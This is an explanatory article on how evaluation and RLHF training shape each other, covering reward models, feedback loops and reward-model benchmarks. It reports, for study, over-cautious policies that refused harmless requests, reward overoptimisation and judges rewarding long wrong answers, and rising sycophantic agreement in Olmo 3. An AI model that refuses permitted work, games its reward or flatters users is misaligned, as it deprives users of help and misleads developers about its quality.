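# How the evaluation of language models and the design of human-feedback training affect each other

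## How human-feedback training works and where evaluation enters

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of which answers are better. Developers use it for qualities that nobody can state as a formula, such as whether an explanation is clear or an email strikes the right tone. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces its ideas to economics, philosophy and optimal control. Researchers introduced the method for games and simulated robots in 2017 and soon applied it to summarizing text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended it to many kinds of instructions. Tutorials still teach the steps used to train that paper's model, OpenAI's InstructGPT, as the standard ones.

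Evaluation enters the human-feedback pipeline at several points. In this pipeline, developers collect preference judgements, fit a model that predicts them, and train a language model to produce answers that this model scores highly. They then have to find out whether the trained model is better than the last one. For open-ended answers, they use the same kind of judgement, asking people or another language model which of two answers is better, and the results influence what they train on next.

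### One prompt through the pipeline

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a tutorial by Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), uses the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. Answer A advises politely acknowledging the delay and giving a reason, and includes a draft with a new deadline. Answer B advises saying that the student was busy and that professors have to deal with it. An annotator, a person who judges answers, picks A. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer make one item of preference data.

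Annotators compare answers because comparing is easier than writing. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors did both. They first wrote example answers, which OpenAI used to fine-tune its earlier model GPT-3, and then ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs to compare.

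The developer next fits a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. The link between those numbers and the annotators' choices is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. If A scores one point higher than B, the formula gives A a 73% chance of winning the comparison. A two-point gap gives 88%, and equal scores give 50%. Because the formula depends only on the gap, adding ten to every score doesn't change the probabilities, and a single score has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.

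Fitting means adjusting the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for one pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when the annotator chose B, so a less expected choice changes the scores more.

Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming that a person perceives each answer's worth as a fixed score plus random noise, and that the noise follows a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution. Under this assumption, disagreement between people counts as noise around one shared score. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Lambert objects that the single score has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and taste all at once, and that real preferences shift with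 context and framing.

The language model now in training, which researchers call the policy, receives fresh prompts that no annotator has labelled. It generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The goal is to maximise

average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the model it started as. It is the average, over the answers the policy now gives, of the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of giving an answer and the starting model's. It is zero if the two models behave alike and grows as their behavior diverges. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

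Zeng and colleagues give a simple formula for the best possible policy under this goal. It multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Suppose the starting model would give the student answer A and answer B equally often, and A scores one point higher. With β at 1, the trained policy gives A 73% of the time. With β at 0.5 it does so 88% of the time, and with β at 0.1, more than 99.99%. A small β thus turns a small difference in reward into near-certainty in the policy, which is harmless when the reward model ranks the answers correctly. OpenAI added the penalty to InstructGPT's training to counter overoptimisation, which is training so hard on a reward that its score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

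Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges the same mathematics to train the policy directly on the preference pairs.

After training, the developer gives the new model and a rival model the same prompts, and judges choose between the answers. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins. Ouyang and colleagues took their test prompts from customers whose prompts they had kept out of training. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt. For these main evaluations, OpenAI used the same team of contractors that had supplied the training data.

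### The instruments of evaluation

Human comparisons are still the reference point for judging open-ended answers, and annotators can record more than which answer they prefer. The annotators who evaluated InstructGPT also rated each answer from 1 to 7 and marked specific faults, such as invented facts. Human data is expensive. Lambert puts a typical contract at about $500,000, and much of the first batches is wasted while the buyer and vendor work out what they want.

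An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade or compare answers, as a cheaper substitute for human raters. Lambert, in *Lecture 12*, dates the rise of these judges to the first years of chatbots, when test questions became open-ended and "evals imitated RLHF training". Many judges use a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. In *Grad2Reward* (2026), the judge receives the prompt, the answer and one criterion, and outputs True or False. If the output is True, the answer earns the points assigned to that criterion. For the student's email, one criterion might be that the reply names a new deadline. According to the survey *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), LLM judges can be biased, can favour models similar to themselves and sometimes apply criteria they weren't given.

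Benchmarks with checkable answers avoid questions of taste. A program compares the model's output with a known solution to a multiple-choice question or mathematics problem, or runs the model's code against tests. These benchmarks still have measurement problems. Lambert reports that a mismatch in answer format can lower a model's score from 60% to near zero, and he treats a gap of about one point between two companies' announced scores as noise. The benchmarks also cover a limited part of what people ask for. In InstructGPT's prompt data, classification and question answering made up about 18% of requests, while open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57%.

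OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company evaluates updates to ChatGPT. A candidate model first goes through automatic test sets, safety tests and hands-on sessions by staff. OpenAI then runs an A/B test, in which it gives the model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers shown side by side and how they use the product.

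All of these instruments can supply a training reward as well as a test score, sometimes with little change. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), a version of GPT-4o grades answers to factual questions during training, using a prompt modelled on the one from SimpleQA, a benchmark of such questions. The same version then grades the trained model on SimpleQA. A different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, grades a second benchmark, which gives the results at least one outside check. The researchers warn that a weak judge may accept long wrong answers, so that training rewards the model for producing them. Lambert describes a move towards shared code for tasks with checkable answers, where developers write a task environment once and use it for both training and evaluation.

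### Four decisions that rest on test results

According to Lambert, laboratories base every training decision on benchmark scores. He estimates that they work to raise their scores on about 50 prioritised evaluations and publish only some of the results. He adds, in the *Evaluation* chapter of his textbook, that most evaluation is meant to give useful signals for new models. Four of the training decisions directly concern human feedback.

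Evaluation results can affect which prompts a developer collects. Ouyang and colleagues trained versions of GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0, and compared them with InstructGPT on customers' prompts. InstructGPT had a win rate of 73% against a common baseline, while the FLAN and T0 versions had 30% and 27%. The researchers concluded that the public collections were not diverse enough for what customers wanted. A developer who accepts that conclusion will gather prompts from users.

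Test results also affect what developers tell annotators. OpenAI revised its instructions throughout the InstructGPT project as it "developed a better understanding of what we wanted to measure". At one stage annotators had to mark answers as potentially harmful, but OpenAI replaced this question with ones about specific faults because it required too much guessing about how people would use the text. OpenAI also deliberately told annotators to put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Ouyang and colleagues describe these last two as what they really cared about.

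Developers must also pick a reward model. The surest way is to train a policy with each candidate and test the resulting policies, but *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2025) calls this prohibitively expensive and proposes cheaper proxy tests.

The last decision is which checkpoint, or saved version of a model, to keep and release. For InstructGPT's supervised starting model, OpenAI kept the version whose answers the reward model scored highest on a validation set. Further training had made the model worse at predicting the contractors' written answers but raised both its reward score and its human ratings, so in this case the reward score was the better basis for choosing. OpenAI also used the reward model to prepare GPT-3 for comparison with InstructGPT. Two researchers each spent an hour looking for the best introductory text to put before GPT-3's prompts, and OpenAI chose the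 text that gave GPT-3 the highest reward score.

### Reward models and evaluation metrics

A reward model used to pick checkpoints serves as an evaluation metric. In the Bloomberg position paper *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models and metrics are largely the same kind of tool in different roles. Both take generated text and return a score meant to match human judgement. People building either one must decide whose judgements to collect and how to combine them, and the resulting tools share faults, such as scoring long answers too highly. Metrics tend to measure one narrow quality, while a reward model has to cover many tasks and its owner's policies on what to refuse.

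Evaluation metrics and training rewards used to be more closely linked. Around 2016, researchers in translation and summarisation were already using metrics as rewards. Those metrics counted words shared with a reference text, and models trained on them learned to produce the right words in sentences that did not read like natural language. Metrics that compared meaning reduced the problem. According to Gehrmann, the work that led to InstructGPT largely overlooked this experience. His claim that the InstructGPT paper contains no evaluation of its reward model goes too far, because the paper reports that its reward models predicted its own annotators' choices 72% of the time.

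To measure the separation, Gehrmann collected up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025 and searched the works they cite for words such as "metric" or "reward". Fewer than 10% of citations crossed from one field to the other, whereas almost 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other work on reward models. He asks readers to treat the exact figures with caution, because a keyword search misses some papers and miscounts others. A low citation rate also doesn't show that the separation has harmed either field.

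Two small experiments address that second point. In one, he ran CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on a test built for reward models, where the task is to pick the translation that human raters scored higher. For translations from English into Chinese, it was right 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o. From English into German, it came within a percentage point of the best language model. It did much worse on translations into English, with 59% from Chinese against GPT-4o's 77%. The old metric would have been a useful baseline, but it does not replace the newer models.

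In the other experiment, language models judged whether a summary was supported by its source article. Their verdicts had a correlation of at most 0.50 with human verdicts, compared with 0.59 for a dedicated metric. That metric had an advantage because it was trained on data from the same collection, and the language models date from 2025 or earlier.

Gehrmann wants the fields to share their methods for collecting data, handling ties and checking scores, and to try new techniques on both kinds of benchmark. He opposes merging the fields because of Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. A learned score matches human preference well on common inputs but less well on rare ones, where the scoring model relies on accidental patterns. Training then pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including rare cases. A reward model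 that has learned to associate politeness with winning will rank the student's two answers correctly, but a policy trained hard against it might produce grovelling apologies that no student would send. If the developer tests with the same reward model, the test score rises too. This is a shared error, meaning that the reward and the evaluation misjudge quality in the same direction. Gehrmann also fears a monoculture in which a few benchmarks determine what everyone optimises.

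A judge also needs different qualities when it supplies training rewards than when it evaluates finished models. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures a judge's accuracy separately from its usefulness as a reward. Its training algorithm samples eight answers per prompt and learns from the differences between their rewards. If six answers receive 0.8 and the others 0.6 and 0, 15 of the 28 possible pairs are tied, and the algorithm can't learn which answer in those pairs is better. Such coarse grades may be good enough for comparing two finished models over thousands of prompts.

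Using different tools for training and evaluation does not by itself make their errors independent. In the summary experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict 89% of the time, although human raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Gehrmann infers that the two models respond to similar features in the text. The language models he tested matched the human labels in 70% to 74% of cases. Combined with the 89% agreement rate, this implies that Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both departed from the human label in more than a fifth of cases. Some of those labels are surely wrong, given how often the raters disagreed. Even so, a developer who trained against one of these models and tested with the other would get much less than two independent judgments, even though the models come from different companies.

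## How evaluation results shape the next round of feedback

Developers use test results to decide which preference data to collect next. A developer tests the current model, finds the kinds of prompts on which it performs poorly, has it generate new answers to such prompts, and asks annotators to compare those answers. The developer then refits the reward model with these comparisons included, trains the policy again, and repeats the cycle by testing the result.

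Evaluating the model between rounds keeps developers from paying for feedback they no longer need. Suppose a model now gives good advice about late assignments but bad advice about disputed grades. If the reward model already assigns a 99% probability to the annotator's choice on a late-assignment pair, the loss on that pair is 0.01, and training on it barely changes the reward model's scores. If the reward model scores a disputed-grade pair as a tie, the loss is 0.69, and training on that pair changes the scores more. Without testing the model, a developer can't tell which topic still needs annotators' time.

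The comparisons should use the model's own recent answers because the reward model will have to score those. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes preference data as changing with the policy. Training on a fixed collection of other models' answers teaches the policy about answers it would rarely write, and some methods compensate by giving those answers less weight. Training on the policy's own answers avoids this mismatch, but it takes more computation and can be somewhat unstable when the answers are poor.

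### The weekly loops of 2022 and 2023

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe an early loop between evaluation and training at Anthropic. Crowdworkers (paid online workers) chatted with the company's models and saw two answers at each turn. When the task was to get help, they picked the more helpful and honest one. The answers could come from the same model or from two different models. When the models differed, the choice was used both to rank them and to train the reward model.

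The team collected its helpfulness data in three stages. The first 44,000 comparisons were of answers from a model that had no human-feedback training. The next 52,000 used best-of-n, usually with 16 answers. The last 22,000 came from trained policies, which the team replaced about once a week for about five weeks. Each time, it added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models, and used those to train new policies. Human-feedback training tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so the team gave crowdworkers several versions at once, which also let it compare the versions.

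Meta used a similar loop for its Llama 2 chat models. According to *Llama 2* (2023), annotators wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two model variants and rated how much better their choice was on a four-step scale. Meta collected more than 1.4 million of these comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions with human feedback. It set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test its reward models. To choose between candidate policies, it first looked at the latest reward model's scores, with a second, more general reward model as a check, and had people evaluate only the major versions. In the next annotation round, it drew answers from both the old policy and the new one, so the round produced training data and also compared the two versions without a separate evaluation.

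Using the same judgements to rank models and to train the next reward model saves money, but any bad habit of the annotators then affects both. Anthropic's crowdworkers, for example, often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work.

Training that concentrates on the newest answers can also damage older skills. Meta trained its third version only on answers sampled from the second, and it was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. Staff noticed this by reading the model's output. Meta then added the best answers from all previous rounds to the training data, and says this solved the problem, though it published no figures.

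### Loops in later model reports

For its next generation of models, Meta kept the loop and used test results more deliberately. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes collecting new preference judgements in every cycle and writing more complex prompts in areas where the model lagged. Reviewers of the data also gave annotators feedback on their work. Meta trained each reward model on all the preference data it had, but used only the latest batches for DPO. Answers that the policy no longer produces are probably less useful for training it directly.

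*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026), one of the most detailed recent accounts, describes 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After releasing a version, the team sampled users' conversations with it, removed near-duplicates and sent a selection to annotators. The annotators ranked replies, marked faults and rewrote bad replies. The team then refitted its reward models to the enlarged data and trained the next version.

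Before the public launch in July 2024, annotators compared each new version with the previous one, following much the same procedure they used to produce training data. After the launch, the team relied on seven-day A/B tests that measured how many people used the characters (engagement breadth) and how much they used them (engagement depth). Seven of the eight versions released after the launch improved on the previous version. These tests relied on users rather than annotators, but they measured product use, and people can use a product a lot without benefiting from it.

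Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, shows that current developers don't always collect preferences through such a loop. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the chosen answer in 125,000 of its preference pairs comes from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a model with 0.6 billion, so nobody has to judge which is better. A GPT model judged another 125,000 pairs, and 10,000 more cover longer conversations. The developers explain in *Olmo 3* (2025) that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than how good either one is. They still used evaluation results to choose between checkpoints.

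As a side effect of the preference stage, the rate of sycophantic agreement (agreeing with a user who is wrong) more than doubled in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and stayed high through the next stage. Training only on the GPT-judged pairs produced less sycophantic agreement than training only on the pairs from large and small models. A developer could use this result to change the mix of data for the next model, but would have to test for sycophancy to find it.

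### Why reward models and judges go out of date

Developers fit a reward model to answers from earlier policies, and training then produces a policy that writes different ones. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, explains that the first comparisons involve mostly low-scoring answers, so the reward model has little evidence about the high-scoring answers that a trained policy produces. As training pushes the policy toward those answers, the reward model's scores can stop matching people's preferences. Bai and colleagues observed such a mismatch between the reward model's predictions and crowdworkers' ranking of the policies as training went on, and they attribute a significant part of it to the change in the answers.

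Better answers are also harder to tell apart. A reward model that Anthropic trained on all three stages of its data predicted the crowdworkers' choices 74% of the time for the first stage, 70% for the second and 67% for the third. Since the model was trained on answers from every stage, unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the whole decline. Llama 2's helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators about 81% of the time when they called one answer significantly better, and 55% when they saw almost no difference. Refitting a reward model helps with unfamiliar answers, but it can't make two nearly equal answers clearly different.

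Nie and colleagues measured how quickly their reward models became outdated by testing models from four dates in 2024 on batches of comparisons from those same dates. The table gives each model's accuracy on past conversations that annotators read and judged.

| Last data used for the reward model | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
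| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

The September model did much worse on comparisons collected less than a month later. It predicted 50.3% of the choices annotators made in October while chatting live with the characters, about the same as chance. Refitted models gained accuracy on new batches without losing it on old ones. But prompts and annotation questions could change between batches along with the policy, so the table can't show how much of the drop came from new answers alone.

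Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, isolated the effect of the answering models by drawing olympiad-style mathematics problems with known solutions from the same source and changing only the models that answered them. Each test pair contained a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model, and the judge had to pick the correct one. One group of answering models was weaker and mostly older, and solved 17% to 26% of the problems. The stronger group solved 42% to 50%. The researchers trained three language models as judges on the weaker group's answers, each with three training methods.

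All nine judges did worse on the stronger group's answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Judges trained on the stronger group's answers instead did better on them, by 0.3 to 7.6 points. With DPO training, the paper's charts show a gain of 4.4 points for the largest judge and 7.0 for one of the smaller ones, which contradicts the paper's claim that larger judges gain more from new data under DPO. The judges trained on stronger answers could also replace the old judges on weaker answers, where they scored between 3.3 points lower and 2.1 points higher.

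A developer may not have to train a new judge each time. The researchers also took judges trained on weaker answers and continued their training on stronger ones. For two of the three models, these judges performed within a point of new judges trained on the stronger answers. But new answers to old questions are not enough, because nearly all the judges did worse on questions that were missing from their training data, by as much as 10.2 points.

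These losses are small compared with those in Meta's table, and the experiment differs from a feedback loop. It sorted the answering models by strength rather than release date, so a model from September 2024 counts as strong and one from October 2024 as weak. More importantly, nobody had trained the answering models to score well with these judges. A feedback loop trains the policy to raise the reward model's score, which may expose weaknesses in the reward model that ordinary new answers would not.

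Two experiments tested whether fresh data also improves the policy. Bai and colleagues trained one policy on about 44,000 comparisons from the first stage, and another on the same number drawn equally from all three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy, and the gain didn't come from more data because both policies had the same amount. The crowdworkers came from the same pool that supplied the training judgements, and the researchers suspect that the pool's quality had improved during the project. Nie and colleagues compared training on prompts from the latest model version's conversations with training on prompts from earlier versions. The newer prompts raised engagement depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6% in an A/B test. Together, these results are good evidence for refreshing both answers and prompts. The main objection is that repeated collection is slow and expensive.

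### How results change prompts and instructions

Anthropic changed its mix of prompts after noticing that early policies were too cautious and recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers looked at the reward scores for harmlessness and helpfulness separately. The policy's harmlessness scores were already near the top of the range in the preference data, but its helpfulness scores could still rise. The researchers therefore trained on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, which partly solved the problem.

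Bai and colleagues attributed the model's flat refusals partly to their own instructions. To collect harmlessness data, they had asked crowdworkers to provoke the model and then pick the more harmful of two answers. This showed the reward model what to avoid but gave it few examples of a thoughtful reply to a harmful request, so a flat refusal was enough for a high score. The researchers planned to ask for the best answer in future. They also planned to write clearer instructions, because workers in an early trial had found it confusing to provoke harm while choosing the least harmful reply.

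A faulty test can direct this effort at the wrong problem. Nie and colleagues considered finding hard prompts by choosing those with the lowest average reward. But their reward model scored longer conversations lower regardless of difficulty, and this method selected four times too many role-playing and romantic conversations. If they had not noticed this, they would have mistaken a quirk of the reward model for a weakness of the policy. They switched to prompts on which the model's answers received widely varying scores.

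The team also changed the questions it asked annotators when it saw new failures. The eleventh and twelfth versions of its model used far more emojis than earlier ones, and engagement depth fell by 2.9% with the twelfth. The team revised its guidelines and data mix, and emoji use fell. The model also answered Hindi speakers in English, and the reward model favoured these answers, so the team collected extra comparisons to correct the reward model. These comparisons and other new training data cut the failure rate from 75% to 1.5%.

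Such changes make new data less consistent with older data. If annotators penalise emojis in December but didn't in September, a reward model trained on both batches gets conflicting signals. Nie and colleagues found that new batches did not reduce accuracy on old ones, which they attribute to keeping their guidelines mostly constant. A team therefore has to weigh each correction against keeping its earlier judgements comparable with new ones.

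Better instructions and tools can make annotators' judgements much more useful for training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) compares three ways of collecting human judgements for a reward model. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, their judgements raised the reward model's score by 0.4 points. Adding guidelines and a language model's description of what a good answer needed raised the gain to 1.1 points. When annotators could also check answers with search engines and leading language models, the gain was 3.2 points. This extra guidance also gives whoever writes the instructions more influence over which answers the reward model will score highly.

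An evaluator's preference can enter the feedback data through the instructions given to annotators. In an invented example, a developer has graders compare its assistant with a rival, using a form that takes off points for missing detail. The assistant wins 45% of the comparisons, and most of its losses are short answers. The developer then tells annotators to choose the fuller answer when both are correct. The longer of two equally correct answers now wins 70% of the time, up from 50% in earlier data.

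The longer answer now gets 0.85 points more reward under the Bradley–Terry formula. If the starting model writes the long and short versions equally often, the policy that best meets the training goal writes the long version 84% of the time when β is 0.5, and almost always when β is 0.1. The developer repeats the test with the same form, and the win rate rises to 60%.

The rise would look the same whether the extra text helped readers or wasted their time. If the short answers had left out things people needed, the loop corrected a real fault. If people wanted short answers, the grading form's mistake is now in the annotation instructions, the preference data, the reward model and the policy, and repeating the test can't reveal it because the test contains the same mistake.

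Length influences real votes, and its influence can change between rounds. *RSI Arena* (2026) reports human votes on language models trained by AI agents. In a statistical model of those votes, the weight on length was 0.17 in the first stage and 0.39 in the second. In the second stage, an NVIDIA model led with 1,134 rating points, while a model trained by an agent called Astra had 1,041. After an adjustment for style, the two were roughly level, at 1,054 and 1,061 respectively. A developer working from the unadjusted ranking might tell annotators to reward longer answers like the leader's. The adjusted ranking gives less reason to do so, although the adjustment may also remove credit for detail that voters found useful.

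## Choosing a reward model by its test score

Developers who refit their reward model every round usually have several candidates, which differ in starting model, training data and settings. Training a policy with each one costs too much to do routinely, so developers test the reward models directly. The usual test is a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is already known. The reward model scores each answer separately and gets a pair right if it gives the better answer the higher score. Accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right, and guessing would give 50%.

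### Where the known answers come from

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) built *RewardBench*, the first widely used test of this kind, from 2,985 pairs of answers. They looked for pairs where anyone could check why one answer was better, because annotators disagree so often that accuracy on older preference data peaks at 60% to 70%. In the coding pairs, one answer works and the other contains a bug. In the safety pairs, the better answer refuses to produce harmful text but doesn't refuse a harmless question that contains an alarming word. Many chat pairs compare an answer from a strong model with one from a much weaker model. In some of the harder chat pairs, the worse answer is well written but responds to a slightly different question.

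The researchers thus assume that each pair has one right choice for everybody. This is reasonable when the choices differ by a bug, but less so when they differ in tone. A reward model can also score well for the wrong reason. In the mathematics pairs, people wrote the correct solutions and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a reward model that favoured human writing would do well.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the test harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one good answer and three bad ones, which lowers the expected score from guessing to 25%. About 70% of the prompts come from unpublished conversations between users and chatbots. Earlier tests often reused prompts from the benchmarks that developers run on finished models, so a reward model's score and the policy's score could rise together just because the tests shared questions.

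RewardBench 2 gets its labels in different ways depending on the topic. Programs check whether an answer obeys an instruction such as avoiding a certain letter. For mathematics, the researchers took the answer that models gave most often and then checked every item by hand. For factual questions, GPT-4o and then Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged whether each answer was accurate, and the researchers dropped the roughly 30% of items on which the two disagreed. A factual mistake that both models make can still remain in the labels.

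One set consists of questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". The reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the correct and wrong answers' scores should be larger than the spread among the correct answers' scores.

The third test, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. Part of it consists of 16,038 votes by 6,120 users of Chatbot Arena, a public site where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. The rest consists of questions with checkable solutions, each answered 32 times by the same model. The researchers wanted natural mistakes because planted ones may look different from the errors that a reward model has to score during training. They assume that many votes together show what people want and that experts would always prefer a correct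 answer to an incorrect one, but these assumptions conflict when voters prefer an incorrect answer.

### Three different targets

High accuracy on such pairs is useful to a developer only if it leads to a better policy. Lambert and Calandra argued in *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) that developers take this link for granted. They call the problem objective mismatch. The term comes from research on programs that learn to predict their surroundings and use those predictions to plan, where the program that predicts most accurately doesn't always make the best plans.

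Human-feedback training has three targets: the reward model's agreement with recorded choices, the policy's reward, and the result of the final evaluation, such as votes or solved problems. Success on one may not carry over to the next. According to Lambert and Calandra, developers commonly treat a rising reward as proof that the model is improving, although nobody has shown that the two are correlated.

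For example, a Llama 2 chat model refused to explain how to kill a Linux process, which means stopping a program. A reward model that overvalues caution could produce this behaviour and still agree well with annotators on held-out pairs. The policy's reward would also rise, so only a test with harmless questions that sound dangerous would reveal the fault.

Lambert and Calandra advise researchers to hold one part of the system fixed while they study another, such as the evaluation when comparing reward models. They warn that the parts otherwise "can quickly become contaminated with each other and correlated". Their paper is a position paper, and the evidence on how well test scores predict policies came later.

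### Do the scores predict trained models?

When Lambert and colleagues published RewardBench, they had not yet tested whether its scores predicted how useful a reward model would be in training. The PPE researchers tested this in September 2024 with nine reward models, mostly popular ones with high RewardBench scores. They generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and scored every answer with each reward model. For each prompt, they paired a reward model's highest-scoring answer, as the chosen one, with a rejected answer from a randomly drawn position in its ranking. The drawn position was the same for all nine reward models. They then used DPO to train one copy of the Llama model on each reward model's pairs, so the copies differed only in which reward model had ranked the answers.

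Chatbot Arena users compared the trained policies and some unmodified Llama models for six days without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes. The policies' ratings ranged from 1,172 to 1,216. The starting model was rated 1,178, and four of the nine reward models produced policies rated no higher than that. Among the leading reward models, those with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce lower-rated policies.

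The table combines those ratings with the RewardBench scores that Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list for six of the nine.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | PPE accuracy on checkable answers | Arena rating of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8 | 56% | 1,173 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 92.5 | 61% | 1,176 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 92.2 | 61% | 1,172 |
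| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 90.8 | 61% | 1,189 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 90.2 | 63% | 1,173 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 89.4 | 64% | 1,200 |

For these six reward models, the correlation between RewardBench score and rating is about −0.7, so a developer choosing among them would have done badly by taking the one with the highest RewardBench score. But all six are strong models within five points of one another, so the correlation doesn't show that a bad RewardBench score is a good sign.

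Accuracy on the human votes was the best predictor of the ratings. The reported correlation was 0.77 overall, and up to 0.80 when the topics on which a reward model did worst were given more weight. Among the subjects with checkable answers, accuracy on mathematics predicted the ratings best. How well a reward model ranked 20 existing chat models barely predicted them. Ranking whole models requires a reward model to be right on average, whereas training uses its judgement of individual answers.

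The votes had an advantage as a predictor because the outcome was also measured by votes on the same site. If Arena users like a certain style, a reward model that scores that style highly will agree with their old votes and train policies that win new ones. When the researchers adjusted the ratings for style, the human-vote tests predicted them slightly less well, while the checkable questions predicted them as well as before. The researchers also compared many combinations of measure and topic against only nine policies, so some high correlations may be due to chance. Four of the researchers had worked on the Athene models, whose reward models took the first two places, though the voters could not have known this.

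Malik and colleagues tested RewardBench 2 on a larger scale. For best-of-n, they had one model write 16 answers to each prompt from seven benchmarks, then graded the answer that each of 113 reward models scored highest. They used a fairly weak model to write the answers because stronger ones got too many right for the choice to matter. The correlation between a reward model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the answers it selected was 0.87. A developer who only wants to select among finished answers can therefore rely on the score quite heavily, at least when those answers vary in quality.

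Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Malik and colleagues trained 17 policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm for this step, each with a different reward model. Twelve of the reward models shared the policy's model family and had training prompts like those used in PPO. Nine of these had RewardBench 2 scores from about 50 to 69, but their policies all averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on nine tasks, up from 54.1 for the starting model. The other three reward models, including some deliberately fitted to reversed preferences, scored 42 or lower and gave clearly worse policies.

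Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest RewardBench 2 score (72.9) also chose the best responses in best-of-n sampling. But it barely improved the policy trained with it, which reached only 54.5. The reward model came from Llama 8B Instruct, while the policy came from Tulu 3, a related model that was trained separately. Such mismatched reward models also scored high on PPE, the original RewardBench and another benchmark. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a top reward model's training recipe to a model from their own policy's family.

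The paper doesn't establish why the family matters. In a separate analysis, reward models tended to rank answers from their own starting model somewhat higher than other reward models did. The paper also reports each policy's best checkpoint across several settings, so the final scores are a little higher than a developer should expect.

Later studies add more cases in which a reward model's general accuracy poorly predicts the quality of the policies trained with it. *R-Align* (2026) reports that judges that explain their verdicts had accuracies between 73% and 76% on one test. Those accuracies had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the trained policies, compared with 0.95 for a measure that also checks the judge's reasoning. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compares policies trained with 17 reward models. Accuracy on a multilingual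 version of RewardBench explained less than 10% of the differences between the policies, while accuracy on the paper's own cultural test explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) makes a similar claim for its own benchmark.

In all three cases, the people who proposed the new test also chose the outcome it had to predict. A cultural test, for example, would be expected to predict cultural quality better than a general test does. The poor results for general accuracy are more convincing than the claims for any replacement because they recur across different reward models and training methods.

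### Why an accurate reward model can fail

Accuracy counts every pair equally, but best-of-n keeps only the answer with the highest score. Suppose a reward model ranks 15 of 16 answers in the right order but puts the worst one first, perhaps because it contains an impressive but invented reference. Of the 120 possible pairs, the model misjudges only the 15 that include the worst answer. Its accuracy is therefore 87.5%, but best-of-16 still picks the worst answer.

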